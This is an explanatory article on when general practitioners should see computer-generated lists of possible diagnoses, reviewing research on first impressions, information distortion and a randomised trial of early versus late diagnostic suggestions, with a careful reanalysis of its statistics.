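# Early diagnostic suggestions in general practice and the case for clinicians reasoning first

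## How diagnostic support works and why its timing matters

A diagnostic support system is software that takes information about a patient and returns a list of diagnoses for a clinician to consider. It is usually meant to bring up a condition the clinician might otherwise miss. Developers have worked on these systems for about half a century, with limited success. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) contrasted them with the software that doctors use every day for prescribing, preventive care and disease management.

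General practitioners (GPs), called family physicians in some countries, see patients outside hospital with new, undiagnosed problems. Most of these problems turn out to be minor, but a few are early signs of something serious. A GP therefore has to notice an uncommon disease even when a common one would explain most of the same symptoms. A list of possible diagnoses might keep the GP from missing it.

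Researchers have given seemingly contradictory advice about when the GP should see such a list. In several experiments, GPs diagnosed more accurately when they saw the list at the very start of a consultation, while seeing it after they had reached a diagnosis brought little or no measurable benefit. Other researchers, including some who studied doctors reading medical images, recommend that clinicians form their own judgement before looking at the computer's advice, so that wrong advice does not sway them.

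### The stages of a consultation

*The person-based development and realist evaluation of a summary report* lists six steps in the Calgary-Cambridge guide, on which medical schools base much of their teaching of the consultation: initiating, information gathering, providing structure, relationship building, explanation and planning, and closing. These steps suit the teaching of communication, but for diagnosis it helps to follow the information through the consultation instead.

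The GP starts with the record, which gives the patient's age and sex, past illnesses, current medicines and risk factors such as smoking. The patient then states what brings them in, known as the reason for encounter. *Help-seeking behaviour in primary care of men and women* reports that GPs in a Dutch registration network code this reason from the patient's literal words, and that it may be a symptom, a complaint or a request for some intervention. "Chest pain" is a reason for encounter, whereas "angina" is already a doctor's interpretation.

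The GP then asks about the problem, does a physical examination and may order tests, whose results may come back after the patient has gone home. Throughout, the GP weighs a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain the problem. At the end, the GP settles on the most likely one and decides whether to prescribe, refer to a specialist, arrange a follow-up, give advice, or wait and see. The diagnosis can still change. In the Dutch network, a GP may first record "tiredness" and replace it with "anaemia" when the blood results arrive.

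A computer can give advice at almost any of these points, including before the doctor speaks. In one commercial system, from the company Ubie, the patient enters age, sex and main concern on a tablet and then answers about 20 questions, each of which depends on the previous answers. The doctor receives a summary of the history with ten ranked diagnoses. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* cites an earlier evaluation that found the patient's final diagnosis among the ten in half of the cases.

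Two other points of entry matter more for the experiments with GPs. Early suggestions are a list of possible diagnoses that appears when the GP has only the patient's record and the reason for encounter. The list has to be broad because it draws on so little information, and many of the conditions on it would drop out after a question or two. Late suggestions appear after the GP has gathered more information and, usually, named a diagnosis, so they can draw on everything the GP has found out.

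### How conventional diagnostic support works

According to Kostopoulou and colleagues, the typical system has always worked the same way. Every step depends on the doctor, who collects information about the patient, decides to consult the program, types in the findings and receives a list.

Early diagnostic programs, known as "expert systems", were designed for baffling cases in which a doctor had run out of ideas. For a long time, the typing alone was enough to put people off. Doctors had to enter symptoms and signs using each program's own fixed vocabulary, and Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) noted in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* that data entry often took more than 15 minutes. The doctor then had to read through 20 to 30 possible diagnoses with detailed explanations.

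Isabel, a web-based program first built for children's medicine, was an attempt to remove that burden. The doctor describes the patient in ordinary words, and the program matches the description statistically against written accounts of more than 5,000 diseases. It then shows ten diagnoses, with more on request, grouped by body system but not ranked by probability. The doctor still has to judge which of them deserve attention, and two doctors who describe the same child differently will see different lists.

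Tests of conventional support on written cases found small gains. In one test, summarised by Kostopoulou and colleagues, 144 hospital physicians worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two older programs, Iliad or QMR. The share of cases in which the physicians' own list included the correct diagnosis rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues gave 76 paediatricians and medical students up to 12 simulated cases each and counted the cases in which a participant left out a diagnosis that an expert panel thought essential to safe care. The average fell from 5.5 cases per participant before Isabel's suggestions to 5.0 after them.

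### Doctors do not know when they need advice

Kostopoulou and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the conventional arrangement. One is that the doctor has to decide to use the program, and doctors do not necessarily know when advice would help. They cite *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005), which compared doctors' confidence in their diagnoses with their accuracy. A later review, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025), supports the point. It covered 77 studies, 33 of which had analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, and found little evidence of a good match. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Both make doubt a poor signal for opening the program, though only overconfident doctors will leave it closed when they need it.

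Their other evidence comes from hospitals. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006), Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues made Isabel available to junior doctors in four English children's assessment units from December 2002 to April 2003. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that the doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time.

The 2% appears to be the 177 episodes with available data as a share of all 8,995 children the four units assessed during the study. Of those children, 6,903 had medical problems that made them eligible. Doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times, or for 8.6% of eligible children. Only 226 of those attempts led to a successful log-in, and Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues had data from 177.

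So doctors wanted advice about four times as often as the headline figure of 2% implies. The units had one to three computers each, internet connections were slow, and some doctors lacked the passwords to get online. The researchers had also told doctors to use Isabel only when they felt unsure, so it is unsurprising that they didn't use it for most children. The conventional design is still flawed, because a tool that doctors try to open for one child in twelve cannot help with the other eleven. But the 2% figure reflects poor equipment as well as misplaced confidence, and on its own it doesn't show how many of the remaining children would have benefited.

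After each consultation, doctors at the same hospitals rated how much Isabel had helped them manage the patient. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues compared these ratings with the measured improvement in the doctors' lists of diagnoses and found a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This suggests that doctors may not reliably recognise when advice is useful. The researchers concluded that support for every patient might do more good than support on request.

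### The advice arrives after a view has formed

The second weakness is timing. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of hearing the complaint, and those first ideas shape what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that these ideas can already have done damage in two ways by the time a doctor has gathered enough findings to type into a conventional program.

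A doctor's early ideas about a diagnosis can distort the information entered into a diagnostic support program. A doctor who already favours one diagnosis may never check for the finding that would count against it, or may treat an abnormal finding as normal because it does not fit. The program then works from a one-sided description and returns a one-sided list. Early ideas can also make the doctor less open to the program's suggestions, since people who have come to see a problem one way find it hard to see it another way, even with the alternative on the screen.

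Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues published an example of such a missed chance. For one of their simulated children, the expert panel had decided that a safe assessment must include both a viral infection of the nose and throat and an infection of the brain or its lining (meningitis or encephalitis). One participant left a required diagnosis out of his initial answer, and he didn't change that answer after reading Isabel's suggestions, which included meningitis and encephalitis. In five cases in the hospital study, the doctor also passed over the missing diagnosis when it was on Isabel's list.

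Late advice can still help. In 104 hospital cases with complete medical records, the share in which the doctor had overlooked at least one important diagnosis fell from 45.2% before Isabel's advice to 32.7% after it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking again, although Isabel had suggested every diagnosis the doctors added. Two of the study's authors worked for Isabel's maker. The doctors had also asked for help because they were unsure, so they were probably less committed to a diagnosis. The timing problem should be worst for doctors who feel certain and would not have asked.

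Kostopoulou and colleagues proposed addressing both weaknesses by having the software produce its list automatically from the record and the reason for encounter. The doctor then does not have to recognise a need for the list, and it appears before the doctor has begun to test any idea. They compared early and late suggestions in an online trial with English GPs, and only the early ones measurably improved accuracy.

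### Premature closure and anchoring

The study of medical error has two terms for what can go wrong with a first answer. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before considering the reasonable alternatives, and anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one meets. Medical writers usually have in mind an answer that the clinician reached alone. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a clinician who mistakes a tear in the wall of the aorta for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting evidence to change course. The first answer can also come from a computer, and "anchoring" here covers both cases.

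Researchers have more often inferred premature closure from a wrong diagnosis than observed it. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure it through reading time. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. For instance, a man with cirrhosis mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The students' average accuracy was 27% without such a detail, 17% when it came at the end of the case, and 11% when it came at the beginning. Only the students who saw the detail at the beginning read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, as though they had made up their minds and were skimming the rest.

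The instructions had told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect. There is also disagreement about what the experiment measured. Al Essa and colleagues regard premature closure as a consequence of misplaced confidence in an early idea, and reject the common description of it as a bias in its own right. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that a finding which really is associated with another disease ought to make that disease seem more likely, even to a perfectly rational calculator. Such a calculator would not care where in the text the finding appeared, though, and the faster reading occurred only when it came first. (The difference in accuracy between the two positions was not statistically significant.)

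### Two orders of work

The other recommendation addresses the risk that the computer is wrong. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012) reports that several earlier studies had suggested doctors tend to accept a diagnosis suggested to them. This tendency leads to error when the suggestion is incorrect. The proposed safeguard is a clinician-first workflow, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing any computer advice. An advice-first workflow reverses this order.

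Suppose a woman of 58 sees her GP with chest pain after a weekend of moving furniture. The GP immediately thinks of a strained muscle, presses on her chest, finds it tender and stops there. She actually has angina, and the pain also comes on when she climbs stairs, but the GP never asks about stairs. If a list of suggested diagnoses that included angina had appeared before the first question, the GP would have had a reason to ask.

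If the program wrongly puts "muscle strain" at the top of the screen, a GP who reads this before forming their own view may adopt it and ask only the questions that go with it. If the GP has already written down "possible angina", the disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

In both versions the patient comes to harm because a first answer went unchallenged. Early suggestions are meant to prevent doctors from fixating on their own answer, and clinician-first workflows are meant to prevent them from fixating on the computer's. But each precaution seems to give up the protection the other offers. Early suggestions are a form of advice-first workflow, because GPs see the computer's ideas before recording any of their own. Clinician-first advocates recommend something very close to the conventional arrangement that Kostopoulou and colleagues criticise. In the hospital study of Isabel,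 for example, doctors had to enter their own diagnoses, tests and treatments before the program would show them anything.

Whether the two recommendations conflict depends on which first answer is more likely to be wrong and harder to abandon. That may differ between a broad list of possibilities and a single confident diagnosis, and between a GP who has heard only "chest pain" and a specialist who is viewing the complete scan.

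## Evidence that a GP's first hypotheses steer the diagnosis

The argument for early suggestions assumes that a disease missing from a GP's first ideas will probably stay missing.

### Where first hypotheses come from

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka studied physicians taking histories from simulated patients and found that they thought of a few diagnoses within seconds. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues note in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) that the physicians had very little information at that point. The physicians then collected more to confirm or reject their hypotheses, and formed new ones if the old ones failed. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method.

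*Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) proposed a model of memory called HyGene (short for "hypothesis generation") that helps explain why doctors first think of so few diagnoses. As *Data Acquisition Dynamics and Hypothesis Generation* describes the model, thinking of a diagnosis is a form of cued recall, much like remembering a name on seeing a face. The patient's symptoms act as cues that activate memories of related past cases, and those memories lead to the doctor's general knowledge of particular diseases. Each plausible disease enters a small "set of leading contenders", limited in size by working memory. These contenders then guide what the doctor asks next and how the doctor interprets the answer.

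On this account, a GP can know a disease well and still fail to think of it. "Back pain" will remind most GPs of the many strained backs they have seen, and only rarely of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. If recall is the problem, a reminder might be enough. But a long list of diseases would exceed working memory, so the GP would soon forget most of it.

### GPs who thought of cancer at the outset

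In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2017) measured how closely GPs' first thoughts matched their final diagnoses. They recruited 90 British GPs for "a study of clinical reasoning" without mentioning cancer. Each GP saw six simulated patients on a website while on the phone to a researcher, who displayed answers to the GP's questions.

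Three of the patients could have had cancer. One had been constipated for a month (bowel cancer), one had coughed for six weeks (lung cancer) and one had had back pain for more than two months (myeloma). None had an alarm symptom such as bleeding, and each had an existing, more common condition that could explain the complaint. The patient with constipation, for example, had irritable bowel syndrome.

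The GPs thought aloud during two of the three cancer cases. Two of the researchers coded what each GP said after reading the opening description and before asking for anything else. In 85 of the 297 recorded openings, the GP talked only about questions and tests, so the coders could not tell whether cancer had come to mind. In the other 212, GPs who mentioned cancer at the outset included it in their final diagnoses 62% of the time (67 of 108), compared with 25% for those who did not (26 of 104).

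That gives an odds ratio of 4.9 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 8.8). An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds of an appropriate referral were about twice as high when the GP had mentioned cancer at the start.

The true odds ratio may be lower than 4.9. GPs eventually diagnosed cancer in 60% of the 85 unclear cases, and counting all the unclear cases as "not mentioned" lowers the odds ratio to 2.4. Also, 117 of the 297 openings came from second consultations, when the same patient returned two or six weeks later without improvement. By then the GP had investigated the case once and might already have diagnosed cancer, so these opening remarks were not really first impressions.

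Cause and effect are also unclear, because GPs who thought of cancer early may have known more about it or worried more about missing it. They might have asked better questions and taken a borderline blood result more seriously anyway. Their early mention of cancer would then be a sign of skill, and suggesting cancer to a less knowledgeable colleague might change nothing. Years in practice do not seem to be the explanation, since more experienced GPs were slightly less likely to mention cancer at the start, although the study was not designed to test this. To find out whether the idea itself helps, researchers have to give it to some GPs and not to others, as Kostopoulou and colleagues did in online trials in England and Greece.

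Evidence from real patients has a similar weakness. *Alignment between the patient's cancer worry and the GP's cancer suspicion*, a study of Danish cancer patients, looked at the time between the first visit about a symptom and referral. Long intervals were most likely when the patient had not worried about cancer and the GP had not suspected serious illness. Vague symptoms could have caused both the lack of suspicion and the delay, although even for cancers that are easy to diagnose, long intervals were more likely without this worry and suspicion.

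Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues also examined why GPs' first thoughts were associated with their final diagnoses. GPs who mentioned cancer at the outset asked more questions relevant to it, such as whether the patient had lost weight or felt tired. These extra questions accounted for 29% of the association. The researchers suspected that much of the rest came from how GPs interpreted the answers.

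### Missing coeliac disease

An earlier study, *Missing celiac disease in family medicine* (2009), had followed GPs' interpretations more closely, and Kostopoulou and colleagues cited it in their argument for early suggestions. In it, 84 GPs diagnosed a simulated 30-year-old woman with three months of abdominal pain. She had coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. Her symptoms resembled irritable bowel syndrome, and the only finding that distinguished the two was anaemia with unusually small red blood cells. A GP could discover this by ordering a blood count.

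Fifty of the GPs (60%) got the diagnosis wrong. The researchers interviewed 38 of them without telling them they were wrong. They took each GP through a record of the information that GP had gathered and asked what the GP had been thinking at each step. Only ten mentioned having considered coeliac disease.

Diarrhoea and pain that eases after a bowel movement can occur in both coeliac disease and irritable bowel syndrome, but the GPs connected them only with irritable bowel syndrome. They also took the absence of weight loss as evidence against coeliac disease, although weight loss is a feature of the advanced disease. GPs who ordered a blood count never did so to test for coeliac disease, and those without a specific hypothesis explained the anaemia away or recorded it as a separate problem. None of the 38 GPs changed their diagnosis while going back over the evidence.

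A list that included coeliac disease would have given 28 of these GPs an idea they did not report having. It might have done little for the other ten, who had thought of the disease and still missed it. The interviews depended on memory. They also covered only GPs who had made the error, so they do not show how many of the successful GPs had thought of coeliac disease early.

The risk is greater when the missed disease can kill quickly. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 GPs a case with some features that suggested a heart problem, others that suggested a musculoskeletal problem, and one that was ambiguous. Forty-seven (56%) gave only a musculoskeletal diagnosis.

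### Measuring information distortion

Information distortion means reading neutral or ambiguous findings as support for a diagnosis the doctor already favours. To measure it, researchers need to know how doctors would judge the same findings if they did not already favour a diagnosis.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, obtained that baseline from a separate control group. In the main group, 102 family physicians read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses, such as heart failure or chronic lung disease in a breathless patient. Each case began with a "steer", a set of findings that favoured one of the two. The doctors then saw a series of neutral findings, rated how far each one favoured either diagnosis on a 21-point scale, and said which diagnosis they now thought more likely. The 36 doctors in the control group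 rated the same findings in random order, outside the cases, so they could not develop a favourite.

A doctor's distortion score for a finding is the difference between their rating and the control group's average. It is positive if the rating leans towards the diagnosis the doctor currently favours. Suppose the control group's average is midway between heart failure and lung disease, and another doctor rates the finding two points towards heart failure. The score is 2 if that doctor already favours heart failure and minus 2 if they favour lung disease.

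Average distortion was 1.04 points among doctors with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the rest. It increased with how strongly a doctor believed in the leading diagnosis. The third case ended with findings that contradicted the steer, but 56% of the doctors who had followed the steer stayed with it. Those who distorted more were more likely to stay with it.

Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, noted that this amount of distortion was among the lowest that researchers had reported for any group. They repeated the experiment with a separate 11-point scale for each diagnosis, to see whether doctors were overrating the evidence for their favourite or underrating the evidence for its rival. The 96 GPs in the main group mostly underrated the evidence for the rival, by an average of 0.89 points. They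 also added 0.20 points for the favourite, but this could have been chance. A second experiment compared 85 other GPs' ratings with their own baseline ratings, collected a month apart, and produced almost the same result.

These experiments avoid the main weakness of the think-aloud study. Nurek and colleagues randomly chose which diagnosis to steer each GP towards, so differences in knowledge between GPs cannot explain why they favoured that diagnosis. The experiments also support the argument that GPs give late suggestions less weight than they deserve. But if GPs form a favourite within seconds, even an early list may arrive slightly too late. The experiments also steered GPs by giving them three findings that supported a diagnosis, whereas a list gives them only its name.

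First impressions were also easier to overturn than the theory might suggest. In the third case, every GP saw the same evidence, but the three findings that steered some GPs towards one diagnosis came later for others, contradicting their first impression. Overall, 54% of GPs ended up favouring the diagnosis supported by the later findings, and 33% the one supported by the earlier findings. The second experiment gave similar figures.

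Fewer GPs than in 2012 kept to the diagnosis they had been steered towards, possibly because they had to rate every finding against both diagnoses. Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues cite an experiment with students in which a similar exercise weakened the influence of the first hypothesis. If the rating explains the difference, making GPs weigh each alternative may help more than merely showing them its name.

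In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) gave each of 148 family physicians one of two cases, each with two possible diagnoses, one common and harmless, the other rare and serious. The doctors made an initial choice after a brief description, chose which further findings to reveal, and how many, and then made a final choice. The initial choice strongly predicted the final one, with an odds ratio of 4.8, and distortion accounted for the whole association. Doctors who ended with the harmless diagnosis had looked at about as many findings as the others. Of the doctors who chose the harmless diagnosis, 70% made no referral, compared with 3% of those who chose the serious one.

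All of these doctors knew about the serious diagnosis from the beginning, because it was one of the two options. Some still chose the harmless one and interpreted the evidence to fit. The experiment had no group that worked without the two options, so it cannot show how much naming the serious disease helped. It does show that a doctor can consider the right disease at the outset and still decide against it.

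### Letting the patient lead

Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig (2014), in *Inductive foraging*, questioned whether GPs should work from hypotheses so early. They recommended that the GP begin with an open question and let the patient talk about whatever seems unusual or worrying. They argued that GPs should hold off on specific hypotheses until this "inductive foraging" has narrowed the possibilities. In their view, premature closure can happen before a doctor has any hypothesis, when the doctor cuts the patient's account short and starts asking closed questions.

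Their reasoning is that serious disease is rare in general practice, so for almost any patient the best initial guess is that nothing serious is wrong. A single abnormality is strong evidence against that guess, so the GP learns much more from finding one than from another normal finding. Patients know what has changed in their lives, so they can often lead the GP to an abnormality faster than a checklist can.

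In one example, a 52-year-old woman had been tired for three months. Routine questions about depression and medicines revealed nothing. Given time, she mentioned pain at the front of her neck and a flu-like illness six months earlier, which pointed to an inflamed and now underactive thyroid.

There is little direct evidence that foraging improves diagnosis. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig noted that even in the research by Elstein and colleagues, doctors who waited for enough information before forming hypotheses apparently did better in some cases. They also drew on interviews with Welsh GPs about children with meningococcal disease, a dangerous infection too rare for most GPs to learn to recognise from experience. These GPs had noticed a departure from normal, such as a child who would not interact with anyone, or a mother who usually coped well but burst into tears. However, the GPs gave these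 accounts afterwards, and the interviews did not compare diagnostic methods.

For *The Phenomenology of the Diagnostic Process* (2017), Donner-Banzhoff, Seidel and colleagues looked for foraging in real consultations by filming 12 experienced German GPs and interviewing them after each patient. Of the 134 consultations with a new problem to diagnose, 91% included a period of foraging, which typically lasted 34 seconds and supplied an average of 31% of the pieces of information the GP obtained. The GPs tested a specific disease hypothesis in only 39% of the 163 diagnostic episodes, and these tests supplied 12% of the information.

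The researchers counted pieces of information without judging their importance, and acknowledged that the pieces gained by testing hypotheses may have mattered more. They also did not compare the accuracy of different approaches. Their results suggest that many GPs reach a diagnosis without questioning the patient about one disease after another. This does not contradict Elstein and colleagues, because a GP can have a disease in mind while the patient is still talking.

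A list shown at the very start risks interrupting the patient's account. A GP who has just read a list of diseases may go straight to closed questions about them, and the tired woman might never mention her neck. But a broad list for tiredness could well include an underactive thyroid, which would give the GP a reason to test for it even if she didn't mention her neck. One way to keep both benefits would be to show the list after the patient's opening account and before the GP's first closed question. Going by the German figures, this would usually delay the list by about half a minute.

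The computer simulations cannot show whether an immediate list has this drawback, because there was no patient to interrupt. In the think-aloud study and the online trials of early suggestions, GPs read a short description and then received only the information they asked for.

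## Online trials with simulated patients in England and Greece

A randomised trial can separate the effect of an early idea from the skill of the GPs who have it, which the think-aloud study could not do. In England, Kostopoulou and colleagues randomly assigned 297 GPs to receive a list of possible diagnoses early, late or not at all while diagnosing simulated patients. A second trial repeated the experiment in Greece.

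### The GPs and their nine patients

A national research network invited practices across England to take part, and interested GPs contacted the researchers. The researchers paid them at standard clinical rates for about three hours' work. The volunteers, including 30 trainees, had worked in general practice for an average of nine years, but half of the volunteers had five years' experience or less.

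Each GP practised on one case and then saw nine patients in random order. Three had chest pain, three had abdominal pain and three were short of breath. The researchers built every case around a correct diagnosis and a more common condition that could explain some of the same symptoms.

| Reason for encounter | Correct diagnosis | More common competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Angina | Musculoskeletal pain |
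| Chest pain | Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | Chest infection |
| Chest pain | Tuberculosis | Chest infection |
| Abdominal pain | Crohn's disease (a long-term inflammation of the gut) | Enteritis (usually a passing infection of the gut) |
| Abdominal pain | Appendicitis | Urinary tract infection |
| Abdominal pain | Ovarian cancer | Irritable bowel syndrome |
| Breathlessness | Childhood asthma | Bronchitis |
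| Breathlessness | Cor pulmonale (heart strain caused by lung disease) | Flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) |
| Breathlessness | COPD with a narrowed aortic valve | COPD alone |

Some cases were easy, with findings that pointed strongly to the correct diagnosis and little overlap with the competing diagnosis. Others were moderately or very difficult. Earlier evaluations of diagnostic support had used only difficult cases, and the researchers wanted a range closer to a GP's normal workload.

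The cases were still far from normal in that the less common condition was always the right answer, even in the easy cases. A GP who always favoured the rarer of the two main candidates would have got all nine right. So a list could have raised the scores by helping GPs recognise which patients had an uncommon disease, or merely by making them readier to diagnose uncommon diseases in anyone. In a real clinic, that readiness would cause false alarms among the many patients who have only irritable bowel syndrome or a strained muscle, but the trial included no such patients, so its scores don't reflect those false alarms.

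### How the researchers made the lists

The lists came from DXplain, a diagnostic support program designed for general internal medicine. For each patient, the researchers entered only information that a GP's computer could hold at the start of a consultation: age, sex, risk factors, current medicines, past illnesses and the reason for encounter. Two of the researchers, who were GPs, then checked that DXplain's suggestions made sense for British general practice.

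The finished lists averaged 17 diagnoses and ranged from 9 to 22. Every list included the correct diagnosis, but it is unclear from the paper whether DXplain always supplied it or the two GPs sometimes added it. Either way, the trial tested lists at their best, because a program in everyday use would sometimes omit the correct diagnosis.

The diagnoses appeared in a random order that differed between GPs. The researchers did not put the most common diseases first because GPs might ignore those near the bottom. The lists therefore did not indicate which diagnosis was most likely. They served as reminders of what to consider, and GPs had to weigh the diagnoses themselves.

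GPs in the late group saw a shorter list, tailored to the consultation they had just held. The researchers took the full list for each patient and removed diagnoses that the answers to the GP's questions had made unlikely, using exclusion rules that clinicians had agreed beforehand. For example, if a GP asked whether a patient with chest pain was tender over the chest wall and learned that he was not, the late list would omit costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone.

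### One patient as each group met her

One of the nine patients had abdominal pain caused by ovarian cancer, which could pass for irritable bowel syndrome. (The questions in what follows are illustrative, but the steps are those of the trial.)

A GP in the control group, who had no list of suggested diagnoses, read a short description of the patient and her reason for coming, abdominal pain. The GP then questioned one of the researchers by phone, perhaps about the patient's bowel habits and whether the pain eased after she went to the toilet, and could also ask for examination findings and test results. The researcher chose the matching answer from a prepared set, and it appeared on the GP's screen. Unforeseen questions got a stock reply such as "no" or "normal". If everything seemed to fit irritable bowel syndrome, the GP might enter that as the most likely diagnosis without having considered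 the patient's ovaries, choose a plan such as prescribing or referral, and go on to the next patient.

A GP in the early group read the same description, then saw the list for at least 20 seconds before being able to ask anything. The list included ovarian cancer, but nothing made it stand out. The GP had to confirm having read the list before it disappeared, and could reopen it at any time. The consultation then ran as it did in the control group, but a GP who would otherwise have asked only about the patient's bowels now had a reason to ask about persistent bloating or request a pelvic examination.

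A GP in the late group saw the list only after entering a diagnosis and a plan. If the GP had entered irritable bowel syndrome without asking anything relevant to the ovaries, the list would still include ovarian cancer. The GP could then ask more questions, change the diagnosis or the plan, or leave both unchanged.

The researcher on the phone inevitably knew the GP's group and had to judge which prepared answer best fitted each question. The researcher could therefore have helped a GP unintentionally, though not much, because the answers did not vary.

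### What happened in England

With 99 GPs in each group and nine patients per GP, each group diagnosed 891 cases.

| Group | Correct diagnoses (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio against control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% (60% to 67%) | |
| Early suggestions | 69% (66% to 73%) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late suggestions | 65% (62% to 70%) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early group made about 50 more correct diagnoses than the control group. If early suggestions had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (P = 0.027). The evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming, and the lower end of the interval, 1.03, would mean a negligible benefit. The late group did slightly better than the control group, but chance could easily explain the difference.

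Case difficulty affected diagnostic accuracy much more than any list of suggested diagnoses did. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 0.43 times as high in moderately difficult cases as in easy ones, and 0.20 times as high in very difficult cases. The GPs' years of experience made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

GPs with early suggestions did not ask measurably more questions or take measurably longer. This is encouraging for a tool meant for short appointments, because a GP might have worked through 17 suggestions one at a time. A longer search is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. The early group may have asked different questions or interpreted the same answers differently, but comparing the number of questions and the time taken could not show either.

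The researchers also judged each GP's plan, and counted it as inappropriate if it could harm the patient by neglecting or delaying treatment. The odds of an appropriate plan were 52 times as high when the diagnosis was correct. Early suggestions therefore probably improved the plans too, but the paper does not compare the three groups' plans, so the benefit to patients is only inferred.

### One more correct diagnosis in 17 consultations

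A gain of six percentage points is easier to picture as a "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more to benefit. Here the treatment is an early list of suggested diagnoses and the benefit is a correct diagnosis.

GPs in the control group were wrong in 37% of consultations, so their odds of an error were 0.37 divided by 0.63, or 0.59. Early suggestions multiplied these odds by 0.77, roughly the inverse of the odds ratio of 1.31 for a correct diagnosis. This reduced the odds to 0.45, which is an error rate of 31%. The error rate fell by 5.9 percentage points, or about one consultation in 17 (95% confidence interval one in 9 to one in 146).

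Kostopoulou and colleagues arrived at the same number but described it confusingly. They wrote that one patient in 17, of similar difficulty and "who would otherwise have been misdiagnosed", would get the correct diagnosis with early support. The 17 are all the patients whose GPs see a list, including those the GPs would have diagnosed correctly anyway, but the wording suggests that all 17 would otherwise have been misdiagnosed. GPs would misdiagnose about six of the 17 without a list and about five with one. Early suggestions therefore prevented roughly one misdiagnosis in six, considerably more than the one in 17 that the wording implies.

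The figure is also a net one. Early suggestions may have corrected more than one diagnosis in 17 consultations and spoiled a few others.

The number applies only to consultations as hard as these. GPs in the control group were wrong more than a third of the time because the researchers had chosen cases that invite error. If GPs were wrong in only 5% of consultations and early suggestions had the same odds ratio, they would need about 90 lists to gain one extra correct diagnosis. A practice that showed a list for every patient, rather than only in consultations where mistakes are likely, would therefore gain much less from each list than GPs did in the trial.

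### The larger odds ratio of 1.91

The paper gives a second odds ratio for early suggestions, 1.91 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 3.21), and says that the effect "almost doubled" once the analysis took difficulty and experience into account. The 1.91 figure relates to a narrower question, though a reader could easily mistake it for a more accurate estimate of the overall effect.

The first statistical model had a single term for early suggestions, so its odds ratio of 1.31 describes their effect across all nine cases. The second model added the difficulty of the case, the GP's years of experience, and interaction terms, which allow the effect of early suggestions to vary with difficulty and experience. In such a model, the figure for early suggestions alone describes their effect only when the other variables are at their baseline values. The baseline for difficulty was an easy case. For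 experience, it would normally be zero years, unless the researchers had adjusted the scale so that zero meant the average. The second model's figure of 1.91 is therefore probably the estimated effect for a newly qualified GP diagnosing an easy case.

Adjusting for difficulty can push an odds ratio further from 1 even when the underlying effect is the same for every case. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this adjustment alone would have raised the odds ratio only slightly, from 1.31 to about 1.34. The rest of the increase must come largely from the interaction terms.

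None of the interactions was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that early suggestions worked better for one kind of case or GP than another, but the trial was too small to rule out such differences. 1.31 is the figure to use for the overall effect.

The same applies to the paper's alternative number needed to treat of 7. Kostopoulou and colleagues obtained it by combining the odds ratio of 1.91 with the error rate of 37%. But 37% is the error rate for all nine cases, and GPs made fewer errors on the easy ones. The calculation therefore applies an effect estimated for one kind of case to an error rate from a different mix of cases.

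### Did early suggestions beat late ones?

The English trial is the main evidence that early suggestions work better than late ones, and the researchers concluded that developers should prioritize early intervention. But their analysis compared each kind of list with no list. Early suggestions differed significantly from the control and late suggestions did not, which does not establish that early and late suggestions differed from each other. The late group's accuracy of 65% was between those of the other two groups, and a little luck could have moved it either way.

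The published figures allow an approximate comparison. Dividing the odds ratio for early suggestions (1.31) by the one for late suggestions (1.10) gives 1.19, so the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.2 times as high with early suggestions as with late ones. As the three groups were the same size, this comparison should be about as uncertain as the two that the researchers reported. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.5. It includes 1, so the trial does not show that early suggestions were better than late ones, though it leans that way. (The researchers did not report this comparison, and a proper analysis of their data might give a slightly different interval.)

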